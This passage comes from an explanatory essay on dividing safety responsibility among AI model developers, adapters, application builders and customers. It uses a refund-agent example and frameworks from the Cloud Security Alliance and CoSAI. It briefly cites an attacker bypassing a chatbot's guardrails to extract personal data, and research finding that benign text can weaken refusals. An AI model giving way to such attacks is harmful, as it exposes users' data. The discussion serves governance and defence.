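If the software firm downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model changes only when the firm changes it, so the firm's test results stay valid for longer. The firm can also examine the model's internals and keep its customers' conversations from the developer.

The Partnership on AI points out that a developer cannot shut down the systems other people build with its model once it has released the model's weights. If the developer discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it can't make anyone install the new version. It also can't monitor copies that people run on their own machines. A company that hosts the model for others can monitor use, so reports about a downloadable model may have to come from hosts and application developers.

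A downloadable model may also reach the software firm through another company. The Partnership on AI calls companies that fine-tune and redistribute models "model adapters" and says people often overlook them. In the example, an adapter that fine-tuned version 4.1 would break a condition of the AI company's claim. The adapter would have to repeat the tests and make its own claim, or tell its customers that nobody had tested the new version.

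Because nobody can recall a downloadable model, the evidence available before release matters more. The Partnership on AI suggests that developers consider offering a model through a controlled service first and releasing the weights later if nothing serious goes wrong. This would help developers find problems that appear in ordinary use, but not those that appear only after someone fine-tunes the weights.

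The software firm cannot learn how a model was made just by downloading it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a review of 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The firm could examine every number in the model and still not know whether the developer had trained it on stolen customer records.

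### Schemes that assign responsibility

Cloud companies have long published tables that divide security tasks between themselves and their customers, and several organisations have extended the idea to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles: the model provider, the orchestrated service provider (which runs a platform that connects and manages models), the application provider, the AI customer and the cloud provider. In the refund example, the AI company is the model provider, the software firm is the application provider and the retailer is the AI customer.

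Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes version 1.1 of the matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 areas and a 320-question questionnaire. A company selects the controls for its role, puts them in place, and uses the questionnaire to assess itself or a supplier. The software firm could use it to find tasks that it had assumed the AI company was doing. But a supplier that answers "yes" to a question about testing has not shown how good its tests are or which version of its system it tested.

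The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) adds the rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its main example is an attacker who gets past a chatbot's guardrails and obtains personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud provider has to keep its customers' systems apart, and the application developer has to limit what the chatbot can reach. The organisation that uses the chatbot should have decided which data it could see and how to respond to an incident. The coalition expects that without this division, each supplier would blame another.

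For the most independent agents, where people step in only for exceptions, CoSAI departs from its own rule and makes the application developer and the agent platform provider share accountability for what the agent does. The refund agent works this way when it pays small refunds on its own. If the two companies had not agreed who would investigate a double payment, the framework would leave them to settle it afterwards.

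Customers can ignore these divisions. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted its policy on bereavement travel. The airline was responsible for what its chatbot said, whichever supplier was at fault. A responsibility table still helps a company in that position by showing whom to ask for evidence and perhaps for reimbursement.

### Are AI components too entangled?

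A conditional claim is useful only if people can identify the conditions that matter. The programmers of a steering lock can specify what counts as a valid speed reading, but AI developers often cannot specify the conditions their safety results depend on. Before An and colleagues showed that harmless Wikipedia paragraphs could weaken refusals, few developers would have thought to list the absence of such paragraphs as a condition of a safety result.

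ZVEI's guideline also assumes that a software fault either violates a safety requirement or does not, without assigning a probability to the violation. But a language model may handle the same complaint correctly 99 times and wrongly once. *CUBICS* (2026) adapts contracts to machine learning by estimating how reliable a component is in each kind of situation, and how uncertain that estimate is. In principle, one component's estimate can then serve as evidence for the next component's assumptions. However, the paper tests only individual components and leaves chains of components for later work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls for stronger theory about how uncertainty passes from one component to another.

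The objection is therefore convincing against any attempt to calculate the refund agent's safety from separate results for its model, filter and document search. It is much less convincing against the software firm's claim, because the firm tested the finished agent with version 4.1 inside. The firm can record which combination passed without understanding how the components interact. But it has to retest whenever any of them changes, even though most changes will probably be harmless.

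The firm can reduce that work by choosing where one claim ends and another begins. The model, its instructions and the documents it reads affect each other so much that it makes sense to test them together. The payment code can keep its own claim. Claims about the past can also stay separate. If the AI company did not train version 4.1 on customers' conversations, that remains true whatever the software firm connects to the model.

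Some conditions will still be missing from everyone's list. Suppose many of the retailer's customers start dictating their complaints to a phone, which sometimes transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". No company has changed its product, so no claim has visibly lapsed and nobody has a reason to retest. The retailer would have to notice the problem in its monthly comparison of payments with orders and then tell the software firm.
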